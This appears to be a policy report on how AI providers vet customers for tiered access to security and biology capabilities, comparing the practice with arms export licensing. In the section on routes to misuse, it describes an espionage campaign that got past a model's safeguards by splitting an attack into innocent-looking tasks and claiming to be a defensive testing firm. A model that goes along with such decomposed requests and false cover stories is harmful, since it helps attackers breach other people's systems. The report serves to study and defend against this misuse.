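# How AI model providers assess the risk that a customer will misuse a model before granting access

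## What a supplier has to judge before granting access

Some AI model capabilities help attackers as readily as defenders, particularly in computer security and biology. Providers now reserve some of these capabilities for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. For this check, the provider must use some documents and a description of planned work to predict what a stranger will do. Governments that license arms exports have made similar predictions for decades, and other companies make them when they assess whether a customer will use their products to harm people.

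Suppose a small firm does penetration testing, which means testing other companies' defences by trying to break in. The model it uses keeps refusing to write exploits, code that turns a software flaw into a way into a system, so the firm applies for access with fewer refusals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, handles such requests through its *Cyber Verification Program*. A small firm without an accreditation or a public credit for finding a flaw must show a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted work order, test report or client reference from the last twelve months. It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use.

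Suppose that every document is genuine. The provider still does not know:

- who the firm's clients are, if the firm has blacked out their names, or whether each of them agreed to be tested;
- whether the people the firm hires next year will be as honest as the two testers with certificates;
- what work the firm will take on if its present business dries up;
- how well it guards its logins, beyond its own statement that it does;
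- whether the exploit it requests on a given Tuesday will run against a client's server or somebody else's.

### End users, end uses and diversion

Much of the vocabulary for these gaps comes from export control. The end user is whoever will actually use what the supplier provides, and the end use is what they will use it for. In the example, the end users are the testers and the end use is authorised testing. A supplier can be right about the end user and still be wrong about the end use. *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle*, an article from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, points out that people often treat the two terms as interchangeable.

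Diversion means passing a supplied item, or access, to someone the supplier did not approve. International law has no agreed definition, according to a United Nations report on arms transfers, and many writers use the word more broadly. *Diversion Analysis Framework* (Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the unlawful rerouting or appropriation of arms in a way that may change who controls or owns them, and includes redirection to an unauthorised use. Project Ploughshares also counts a changed use by the same recipient. A provider has reason to distinguish changed use from passed-on access, because changed use shows up in an approved customer's own requests, while passed-on access brings in a person nobody has checked.

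In customer vetting, a provider checks an applicant's identity, purpose and trustworthiness before granting access. Applicants who meet set requirements receive an access tier, a level of access that unlocks certain capabilities. In practice, a higher tier loosens some of the provider's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do for a user.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why safeguards alone cannot replace vetting. OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and runs automated monitors that flag suspicious activity. But a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a developer about to fix the flaws or from someone preparing an attack. Blocking it obstructs honest work, which OpenAI concedes has happened, but allowing it may help an attacker.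 To distinguish between these customers, a provider needs information from outside the conversation.

### Four routes to misuse

Some customers intend to misuse a model from the start. Anthropic has described an espionage campaign whose human operators chose the targets and then used the company's Claude Code tool to carry out the intrusions. They split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and told the model that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. An honest testing firm would describe itself the same way. The case is evidence that such a lie is easy to tell. But the operators told it to a model, and no reviewer asked them for certificates and references, so the case doesn't show how often vetting would catch it.

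An honest customer's purpose may also change after it applies, and even a careful reviewer cannot find a plan in an application if the plan does not exist yet. Project Ploughshares gives the example of arms exported exclusively for training that the recipient then uses in security operations. The recipient is who it claimed to be, and its application may have been entirely truthful. A testing firm would do the equivalent if it started probing systems that its client does not own. OpenAI bans this in its rules for Daybreak, its access programme for security work, where it counts exceeding an authorisation as abuse, just as it does acting without one.

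A supplier also has to consider insiders who might misuse access that their employer obtained in good faith. In 2023, two people whose job was to help victims of cyberattacks carried out ransomware attacks with a third conspirator. One worked for the incident response firm Sygnia and the other was a ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. The US Department of Justice says they took about $1.2 million in Bitcoin from one victim. It adds that one of the two joined a fellow conspirator's employer only after the conspiracy had begun, so an earlier check of that firm's staff would have missed a participant. We can't tell from one case how common insider misuse is, and these attacks used ordinary ransomware, but the people involved had the employers and experience that count in an applicant's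 favour.

Diversion is the remaining route. Project Ploughshares, citing American media, reports that American-made armoured vehicles exported to the United Arab Emirates reached a Yemeni militia that faces credible allegations of serious violations of the laws of war. The militia had no obligations to the original exporter. A customer with special access to a model can likewise resell that access, build the model into a product that outsiders use, or have its password stolen. Malaret Baldo and colleagues note that diversion may be deliberate, coerced, negligent or inadvertent, so an honest customer can be its source.

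Providers write rules against this. OpenAI prohibits customers from reselling Daybreak access or extending it to outside users. By default, Anthropic's approval covers only work on the customer's own systems, so the small testing firm needs a second approval before it can use its access for client work, which is its whole business. Clients may then receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but they may not prompt the model themselves.

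Vetting before access is best suited to catching applicants who lie. It can help somewhat with weak logins and poor staff screening, but can do almost nothing about a customer whose purpose changes a year later. OpenAI's application form for organisations, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the company does not expect identification and use-case information to prevent all misuse, and that it also relies on its other safeguards.

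### Three kinds of assessor

State licensing offices, which decide whether a manufacturer may ship arms abroad, have the longest experience with such assessments. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) requires each exporting state to assess, before it authorises an export of conventional arms, whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, among other harms. The state must refuse the export if an overriding risk remains after it has considered possible mitigation. The treaty has been in force since December 2014 and had 118 states parties in August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). The United States signed the treaty but has given notice that it does not intend to become a party.

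Companies in many industries carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for business-related harm to people. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in June 2011. Under the Principles, every business should avoid causing or contributing to such harm, and should try to prevent harm directly linked to its products through its business relationships. The Principles create no new obligations in international law.

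An AI provider grants or refuses permission case by case, like a licensing office, but like any other company it is judging customers whose money it wants. Project Ploughshares warns that even governments may hesitate to find diversion when the finding would endanger a lucrative contract. An AI provider has a more direct conflict of interest. OpenAI's rule that no purchase or contract guarantees Daybreak access only partly addresses this conflict, because OpenAI still decides who gets access.

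The criteria are also looser than the treaty's. The treaty names the harms that a state must consider, although SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observes that the flexible wording lets states reach different results. OpenAI lists four broad factors for Daybreak: identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor is a benefit, and the treaty similarly has states consider whether an export would contribute to peace and security as well as whether it would undermine them.

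### The steps they share

All three kinds of assessor follow roughly the same steps. In the due diligence column below, "leverage" means a company's ability to change the conduct of the party causing a harm.

| Step | State licensing office | Company doing due diligence | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the item | National control list | Parts of the business where the risk of harm is greatest | Capabilities that each tier unlocks |
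| Identify the recipient | End-use and end-user documents, often from the importing state | Customers and others linked to its products | Proof of identity or business registration, description of the work |
| Assess | Potential for the harms named in the treaty; risk of diversion | Actual and possible harm to people, in consultation with them | Trustworthiness, intended use, risk |
| Mitigate | Assurances, joint programmes with the importing state | Use of leverage over the customer | Security requirements, limits on users, bans on resale |
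| Decide | Refusal if an overriding risk remains | Whether and how to go ahead with the relationship | Approval, a lower tier, or refusal |
| Monitor | Record-keeping; little checking after delivery | Regular tracking of results | Logs, automated flags, human review |
| Withdraw | Reassessment encouraged, no express duty to revoke | Ending the relationship if leverage fails | Narrower access or none |

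The assessors differ most in the last two rows. The treaty only encourages a state to reconsider an export licence when new information arrives, and Project Ploughshares adds that penalty clauses in long contracts can deter a government from cancelling. Due diligence is meant to be repeated before major decisions and at intervals throughout a relationship. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A provider can enforce such a clause within minutes because of the way it supplies the product.

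### What differs when the item is an AI model

Most customers get hosted access, which means they send requests to a model on computers that the provider controls, directly or through a cloud company, and never receive the model itself. The provider can log the requests, loosen safeguards for named people, and cut a customer off. In OpenAI's Codex coding app, even an approved Daybreak user gets the standard safeguards until they switch the special access on. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds the user limit for one of the higher tiers loses its special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. An arms exporter lacks this kind of control because a rifle works for whoever holds it. A model provider can therefore partly undo a bad approval, although it cannot take back an exploit that the model has already written.

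A provider loses much of its control over a model when it publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can then run the model, and the provider can't log its use or shut it off. A skilled user can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Weights are harder to control than arms in this respect because they are easily copied, while an armoured vehicle can be in only one militia's hands at a time. Public release also leaves no applicant to vet, so the provider has to make a single judgement about all users in advance.

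Turning an attacker away from a hosted model prevents little if a freely available model is good enough for the attacker's purpose. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that many models with strong cyber capabilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Vetting matters most for capabilities that hosted models have and freely available ones lack.

Providers also face far more applicants than an arms licensing system designed for tanks, warships and other military equipment. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. By September the programme had thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier within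 two days. Many applicants are individuals, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software or researchers who look for flaws in return for rewards, and a provider may have little more to judge them by than a photo identity document, a selfie and a description of the work. An arms exporter can ask the importing government for end-use documents, but a provider has no equivalent authority to ask about a freelance researcher.

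OpenAI handles the large number of applicants by automating its assessments, using objective criteria where it can. It argues that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate. The UN Principles instead advise a company with more business relationships than it can examine to start with the areas where the risk of harm is most significant. Access tiers let a provider partly combine the two approaches. OpenAI and Anthropic generally limit individual applicants to the lowest special tier and reserve slower, more demanding reviews for organisations that want offensive capabilities.

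A model provider's largest advantage over an arms exporter is that it can see how customers use its product. Project Ploughshares writes that few states have the people and money to check what happens to arms after delivery, and that diversion tends to happen covertly and in remote places. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in detail, including the cover story, because the attackers had given that story to its model.

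But providers can see less of how some customers use a model. Some business customers have the option of zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests. Others reach a model through another company's platform, where OpenAI says it may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose. OpenAI warns that it may limit its most permissive models in both situations. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its programme but exempts some organisations. For now, it offers the programme on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service only to those exempt organisations, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

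Even a complete log records only what the customer typed and what the model did in response. When the small testing firm asks for an exploit for a particular server, the request looks the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed to the test. The owner's written permission would settle the question, but the firm keeps that document in its own files.

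## Deciding which capabilities need a customer check, and building the tiers

Providers don't vet most of their customers. Anyone can use the generally available Claude and GPT models to review code or patch a known flaw without applying for special access. A provider needs a customer check only when a capability is too dangerous to offer everyone but useful enough that some customers should have it. To find such capabilities, the provider tests each new model and compares the results with thresholds in its safety framework, which sets out the safeguards that a model's capabilities require. The provider then blocks the dangerous capabilities in the public version and offers approved customers a version with fewer blocks.

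### Testing a model against a threshold

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, distinguishes two levels of danger for chemical and biological weapons. At the lower level, a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to create, obtain and deploy known weapons. Anthropic already treats several Claude models as having this ability. At the higher level, called CB-2, a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new weapon.

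Before it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached CB-2. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes three kinds of test. Experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, automated evaluations scored it on set tasks, and a tabletop exercise paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts to see whether the models could match human specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor but still fell short of CB-2, so it kept the predecessor's safeguards, which restrict access to research biology.

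Outside reviewers who studied the public evidence agreed that the model probably fell short, but they criticised how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. Anthropic relied mostly on the opinions of people who had worked with the model, possibly fewer than ten of them, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also doubted one of the automated tests, in which the model had to analyse and design RNA sequences. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. It gave the model a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Too small a budget may make a model look weaker than it is, so a dangerous model could seem safe.

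Their strongest complaint was that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, though Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks, such as the model acting on its own. Anthropic may still be right about Mythos 5.1, but its finding determines what every biologist is allowed to do with the model, and it rests largely on the judgement of a few specialists.

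Although the model fell short of CB-2, the lower level was still enough to justify restricting its general release. In computer security, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower risk category of a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, but still restricted it after finding that it had the strongest security capabilities of any model the company had released. Besides checking whether a model crosses a threshold, a provider must therefore judge how much legitimate work its safeguards will block and whether it can tell the people doing that work from everyone else.

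### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Claude Fable is the public version, while Claude Mythos has more permissive safeguards and goes only to vetted customers. This was true of versions 5 and 5.1, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms it for the current pair, released in November 2026.

The difference is mainly in the classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect requests and answers in a restricted field. When a classifier detects one on Fable, it sends the request to a less capable Claude model. Users call this a fallback, and innocent questions can trigger it.

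Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons why the model launched with almost all biology blocked. The company's tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere, and harmful biology often looks like ordinary research. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, began by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

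Anthropic says building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the public release by weeks or months. It chose to block too much at first and narrow the block later. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't.

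The remaining block keeps honest scientists from valuable work. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to chosen targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the lab. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. A drug researcher with an ordinary Fable account can't use the model for this.

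In security, Anthropic draws the line between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Fable 5 stopped many requests to look for vulnerabilities, but Fable 5.1 allows them. Penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still trigger a fallback. The company expected the change to reduce interruptions in its coding tool by about 60% per session. Some defenders who would have needed special access no longer did.

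Restricting models by name alone would not work for long, because cheaper models catch up. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81.3% on CVE Rediscovery, a benchmark named after the public catalogue of software flaws. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers could use, had scored 78.3%. Opus 5.5 is on general sale, so Anthropic has to put safeguards on it too, and its access programme has to cover both models.

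### From structured access to application forms

The idea of controlling access this way predates the programmes. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer offers hosted access to a model instead of publishing it. He wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while leaving the safe ones available.

Official guidance later took up the idea, but in little detail. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives limiting access to vetted users as an example of how a provider can release a model in stages. A January 2025 draft on misuse from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats limits on access as one of several safeguards that a developer can match to the risk. Neither document specifies who should qualify or how many tiers a provider should have, so companies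 have decided this themselves.

Anthropic started by providing an early Mythos model to a small number of organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the project began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including large technology, cloud, security and financial firms. In June, Anthropic announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It also launched Mythos 5 that month, offering it first to Glasswing partners.

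Smaller security teams had a separate route, the Cyber Verification Program, which at first had a single level of access and loosened safeguards only on less capable models. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers and added Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). OpenAI had opened its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber (now called Daybreak), to individuals much earlier in the year.

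### The security tiers in late 2026

The table sets out the tiers of both companies. Red teaming here means imitating a real attacker to test an organisation's defences.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who may apply | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI standard access | Secure coding, code review, patching and general defence, under standard safeguards | No application | Any customer |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting and fixing flaws, with fewer refusals on some general models | Organisations and adult individuals | The approved individual, or users and projects that an administrator switches on |
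| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development, with fewer refusals on more models, plus the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber | Businesses and other organisations | Users and projects that an administrator switches on |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | The same work as Daybreak Red, with a newer specialised model | Daybreak Red organisations, by separate approval | Users and projects within that approval |
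| Anthropic standard access | Code review, patching known issues, sorting security alerts | No application | Any customer |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals on any paid plan | No default limit; an individual's approval covers one person |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, writing offensive tools and exploits | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Up to 75 people |
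| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure in tests, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Up to 25 people |

Anthropic and OpenAI both separate defensive work from offensive work. Anthropic includes its strongest models in every special tier and varies which tasks they will do. For example, an independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 to analyse malware but not to write attack tools. OpenAI also varies which models each tier covers. Its Blue tier loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but customers need the Red tier for looser safeguards on Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models. Individuals can't apply for Red, so a freelance researcher with Blue has to either use an older model or accept more refusals from a newer one.

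OpenAI's approach limits the damage from wrongly approving a customer for the lower tier, because that customer never gets the newest models with loosened safeguards. It also holds back honest defenders, who may face attackers with no such restriction. Anthropic's approach gives defenders better tools but relies more heavily on its classifiers to distinguish analysing an attack from preparing one.

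Some activities remain off limits in all of Anthropic's tiers:

- mass destruction of data or devices;
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic;
- physical damage;
- extortion;
- election interference;
- any request that states a malicious intent.

The last item will catch only careless attackers, since a competent one won't announce the plan. The ban on physical damage is more demanding, because Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and the software that flies aircraft. A tester may look for a way to shut down part of a grid but may not use the model to shut it down. Anthropic expects few organisations to need this tier. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and most operators should apply for Defense Access. Applicants for Specialized Access must show what they can't do with Red Team Access, and the US government takes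 part in the review.

Even the highest tiers leave some safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* warns administrators that its models may still refuse some higher-risk work after approval. Anthropic tells approved customers to expect some mistaken blocks. A security approval also doesn't loosen the safeguards on biology, so a company that works in both fields has to pass both checks.

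### Programmes for the life sciences

OpenAI has built GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for biologists. When it launched the first model in April 2026, the initial customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI reserved access for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and have strong security and governance. In June it opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide. Tarre (2026) adds in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that qualified organisations without an enterprise account could use a workspace that OpenAI manages.

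OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers the programme now has. Rosalind Discovery uses an older model and is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of organisations. Discovery customers have to pass a further review to move up to Rosalind Research.

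OpenAI monitors the lower tier more strictly. It doesn't explain why, but this is probably because it knows less about Discovery customers. A provider can accept a lighter check at the start if it watches the customer more closely afterwards.

Individuals cannot apply alone for either Rosalind tier. A verified member can apply for an organisation, but an owner or administrator must accept the terms before anyone can start. In a US university laboratory without an enterprise agreement, the principal investigator or a designated lead applies for the group. OpenAI approves access through its apps separately from access through its API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model.

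An older OpenAI scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, relaxes restrictions on the company's ordinary models for select institutions that already have service agreements. Approved customers get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, which have both beneficial and harmful applications, but the models still block help with weapons.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also relaxes the safeguards on existing models, including Mythos. When Mythos 5.1 came out, the company had enrolled only its first participants, in partnership with the US government. Researchers can now apply, but OpenAI had a head start of several months. During that time, biologists outside the first group had no approved way to use Anthropic's best model for professional research.

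### Matching the tool to the user

The most explicit method for deciding which users should get access to which tools comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four risk levels and specifies the users for each. It covers tools trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, which academic laboratories often develop.

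| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may receive the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Covers many forms of life but has no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity, and is unlikely to work on other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
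| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Above the lowest level, the framework requires one step less of users who access a model through an API than of those who receive the full model. The extra step makes up for the control a developer loses when the model leaves the developer's computers. At levels 3 and 4, the framework also calls for a licence that bans further sharing, though a licence can't physically prevent copying.

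A developer can also release only part of a model. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new method. A skilled user who also has the training data could rebuild the model, but only with enough computing power. A user who gets the weights has the trained model and doesn't need to rebuild it.

A developer choosing a level first considers how someone might misuse the tool. Carter and Butchello list scenarios for eight types of tool, which they adapted from work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. A tool that designs proteins, for example, might help someone make a toxin more harmful. The level can then rise if the tool was trained or validated on new experimental data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or is useful across many organisms.

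The framework does not give a formula for combining these features. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established practice for assigning the levels, and that a full assessment takes knowledge of weapons development that many developers lack. A university laboratory applying the framework may have to make the same kind of judgement as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1, with far fewer resources. The framework's evidence comes from interviews and a workshop with experts and developers, so it reflects what practitioners think would work. Nobody has yet measured whether these levels reduce misuse.

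Some developers already vary access in a similar way, though not always to prevent misuse. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through an API, but limits downloads of the weights to academic and other noncommercial users. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 model through an API and openly releases a smaller version for academic research. Both companies have commercial reasons to keep the full product to themselves. Microsoft came closer to vetting customers for safety when it worked with the biosecurity organisation IBBIS to set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of how AI-designed sequences could evade the screening of DNA orders.

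OpenAI and Anthropic don't share the weights of their restricted models, so only the framework's API column is relevant to them. Their life sciences programmes resemble level 4 in that column, because applicants need a professional reason for access and OpenAI also requires them to describe their research.

### What the design choices cost

A provider with a single special tier has to give an analyst who studies malware the same permissions as a tester who writes exploits. Extra tiers avoid this, but each one needs its own review. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Red Team Access within two weeks, but in late 2026 it was taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target time for Specialized Access decisions. It gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while they wait.

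Extra tiers also make the product harder to use. A Daybreak customer needs the right combination of tier, model, account and project, and an error in any of them can produce a refusal that looks like a safety decision. OpenAI gives administrators a test request and a long checklist to go through before concluding that they lack access.

Restricting offensive tiers to organisations has a clearer security benefit, because an organisation has administrators who can remove a user and has more to lose from a scandal. But the restriction shuts out the many skilled security researchers who work alone. In biology, Carter and Butchello similarly warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. OpenAI's special offer for academic laboratories, for example, is open only to universities in the United States.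 Researchers elsewhere need an institution with a business agreement or another route to approval.

Hosted access can reduce that inequality as well as add to it. A small laboratory may lack the computers and specialists to run a powerful model even if the developer publishes the weights. An API removes the need for both, so Carter and Butchello argue that a vetted service may reach more scientists than an open release would.

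After approving a customer, a provider still has to decide whether the special access should be on by default. OpenAI leaves it off until an organisation's administrator enables it for particular people or projects. This keeps loosened safeguards away from employees who don't need them, but causes some confusion among those who do. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for large customers but turns Defense Access on automatically for smaller plans. On its Team plan, the access covers every user, including those who don't do security work.

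The bans on passing access to outsiders also limit what customers can build and sell. OpenAI's onboarding rules exclude even security services sold to others, and the company refers customers with such plans to a separate partner programme. Anthropic has begun approving exceptions one service at a time. A company may build a defensive product on Defense Access if the product's users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let outsiders prompt the model freely.

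These limits most disadvantage organisations without security staff, such as a small hospital or a town council. Such organisations are unlikely to qualify for special access themselves and would probably benefit most from a product that a vetted company had built for them.

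## Verifying who the applicant is and what the work is for

A provider reviewing an application for special access needs to know whether the applicant is real, who owns or controls it, whether its stated work is legitimate, and whether that work requires the access. A passport or company registration can largely confirm that the applicant is real. Providers judge purpose from records of past work and signed promises, because no document can prove what an applicant will do in the future.

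### Is the applicant real?

Anthropic asks individual applicants for a government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. An organisation must also provide its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires the physical ID, so photocopies, digital driving licences and employee badges don't count. An outside company, Persona, runs the check. OpenAI also uses Persona to verify businesses that apply for Daybreak, then checks their eligibility and suitability itself.

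A registration number can confirm that a company exists, but not that the person filling in the form works there. Anthropic therefore accepts an organisation's application only from an owner or administrator of its account, and tells organisations to apply from their own email domain if they have one. Applicants who use Claude through a cloud company must also prove that they administer the cloud account.

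Identity checks don't show who is using the account a month later. OpenAI addresses this for individuals by requiring a FIDO2 hardware key, a small physical device that the user needs to sign in. The required security setting also turns off passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text, so someone who steals a password can't sign in with it. The setting can also lock out an honest user who loses every key and recovery code. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline for meeting the requirement as 1 September 2026, but OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October.

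Organisations have had more freedom. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*, OpenAI let them attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing. Anthropic also relies on attestation for Defense Access, where an organisation must state that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require sign-in that resists phishing and stop accepting long-lived keys.

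An identity check can also limit how many accounts one person opens. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government ID before using some advanced models through its API, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days (IT Brew, *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*). This limit makes it much harder for a fraudster to open thousands of accounts, but it hardly hinders a malicious customer who needs only one.

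### Who owns or controls it?

A properly registered company may belong to someone the provider would refuse. Anthropic doesn't allow customers to use Claude in China and some other countries, but companies from those countries kept getting access, for instance through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argues that governments like China's can legally compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer.

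For example, a firm in Singapore would be ineligible if a Chinese company owned 60% of it, even if that company held its stake through a wholly owned subsidiary in London. A firm that was exactly half Chinese-owned would not exceed the ownership limit, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the ownership structure gave the Chinese owners control.

TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that this rule could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions in revenue. It described the move as the first time a major US AI company had publicly blocked customers because of foreign ownership.

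The rule is hard to enforce. A company register may name the shareholders, but a shareholder may be another company in a country that doesn't publish ownership records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how the Chinese AI developer MiniMax sold access to American models through a shell company that had no obvious link to its parent and did not disclose the relationship. A question about ownership on an application form would have caught this only if the people running the shell company had answered honestly.

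Rules about ownership and location also exclude many harmless users. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions of adversarial countries, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such rules are easier to apply because the provider doesn't have to judge each project, but they are less accurate. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. A US government order in June 2026 made the nationality of individual users an issue as well.

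### Is the stated work legitimate?

For Defense Access, Anthropic asks applicants to describe their security work but doesn't require certificates or examples of it. Red Team Access requires more evidence, which depends on the type of applicant.

| Applicant for Red Team Access | Evidence Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of the organisation's security programme, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and certificates, public work or a redacted internal test report |
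| Government red team | The same, without proof of a security programme |
| Established testing firm | One of these: a testing accreditation such as CREST, full membership of the incident response forum FIRST, authority to assign numbers in the CVE catalogue of software flaws, or a recent credit in that catalogue |
| Smaller testing firm | A registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted work order, test report or client reference |

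Accreditation is probably the strongest of these documents, because an outside body has examined the firm and a reviewer can look up the result. But it shows only that the firm met a standard at the time.

A credit for finding a flaw proves skill and some willingness to report flaws, but criminals can have both. Anthropic describes an attacker, probably affiliated with the extortion group ShinyHunters, who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies. The same attacker had broken into and extorted both companies. If the claim was true, even a reference from a victim could have made the attacker look like an honest researcher.

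Redacted test reports show what kind of work a firm does and how well it does it. Testers have good reason to hide a client's name, since the report lists the client's weaknesses, but the reviewer then cannot ask the client whether the test took place. A client reference is better in this respect because the reviewer has someone to contact, although the client may be a friend of the applicant.

The organisation only attests to its background checks, so Anthropic relies on the organisation to decide what counts as an adequate check. Even a thorough check finds only recorded misconduct.

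To make forgery harder, Anthropic encourages applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as public registries and certification directories. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on each piece of evidence must also match the applicant's.

OpenAI relies more on signed promises in biology. An organisation that wants fewer restrictions on the company's general models must complete OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Its research has to fit its institutional mission, and it must warrant that everything in the application is true. The form also covers:

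- policies on misconduct and channels for reporting it;
- controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, and background checks "where appropriate";
- a named person who monitors insider threats and oversees use of the programme;
- notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

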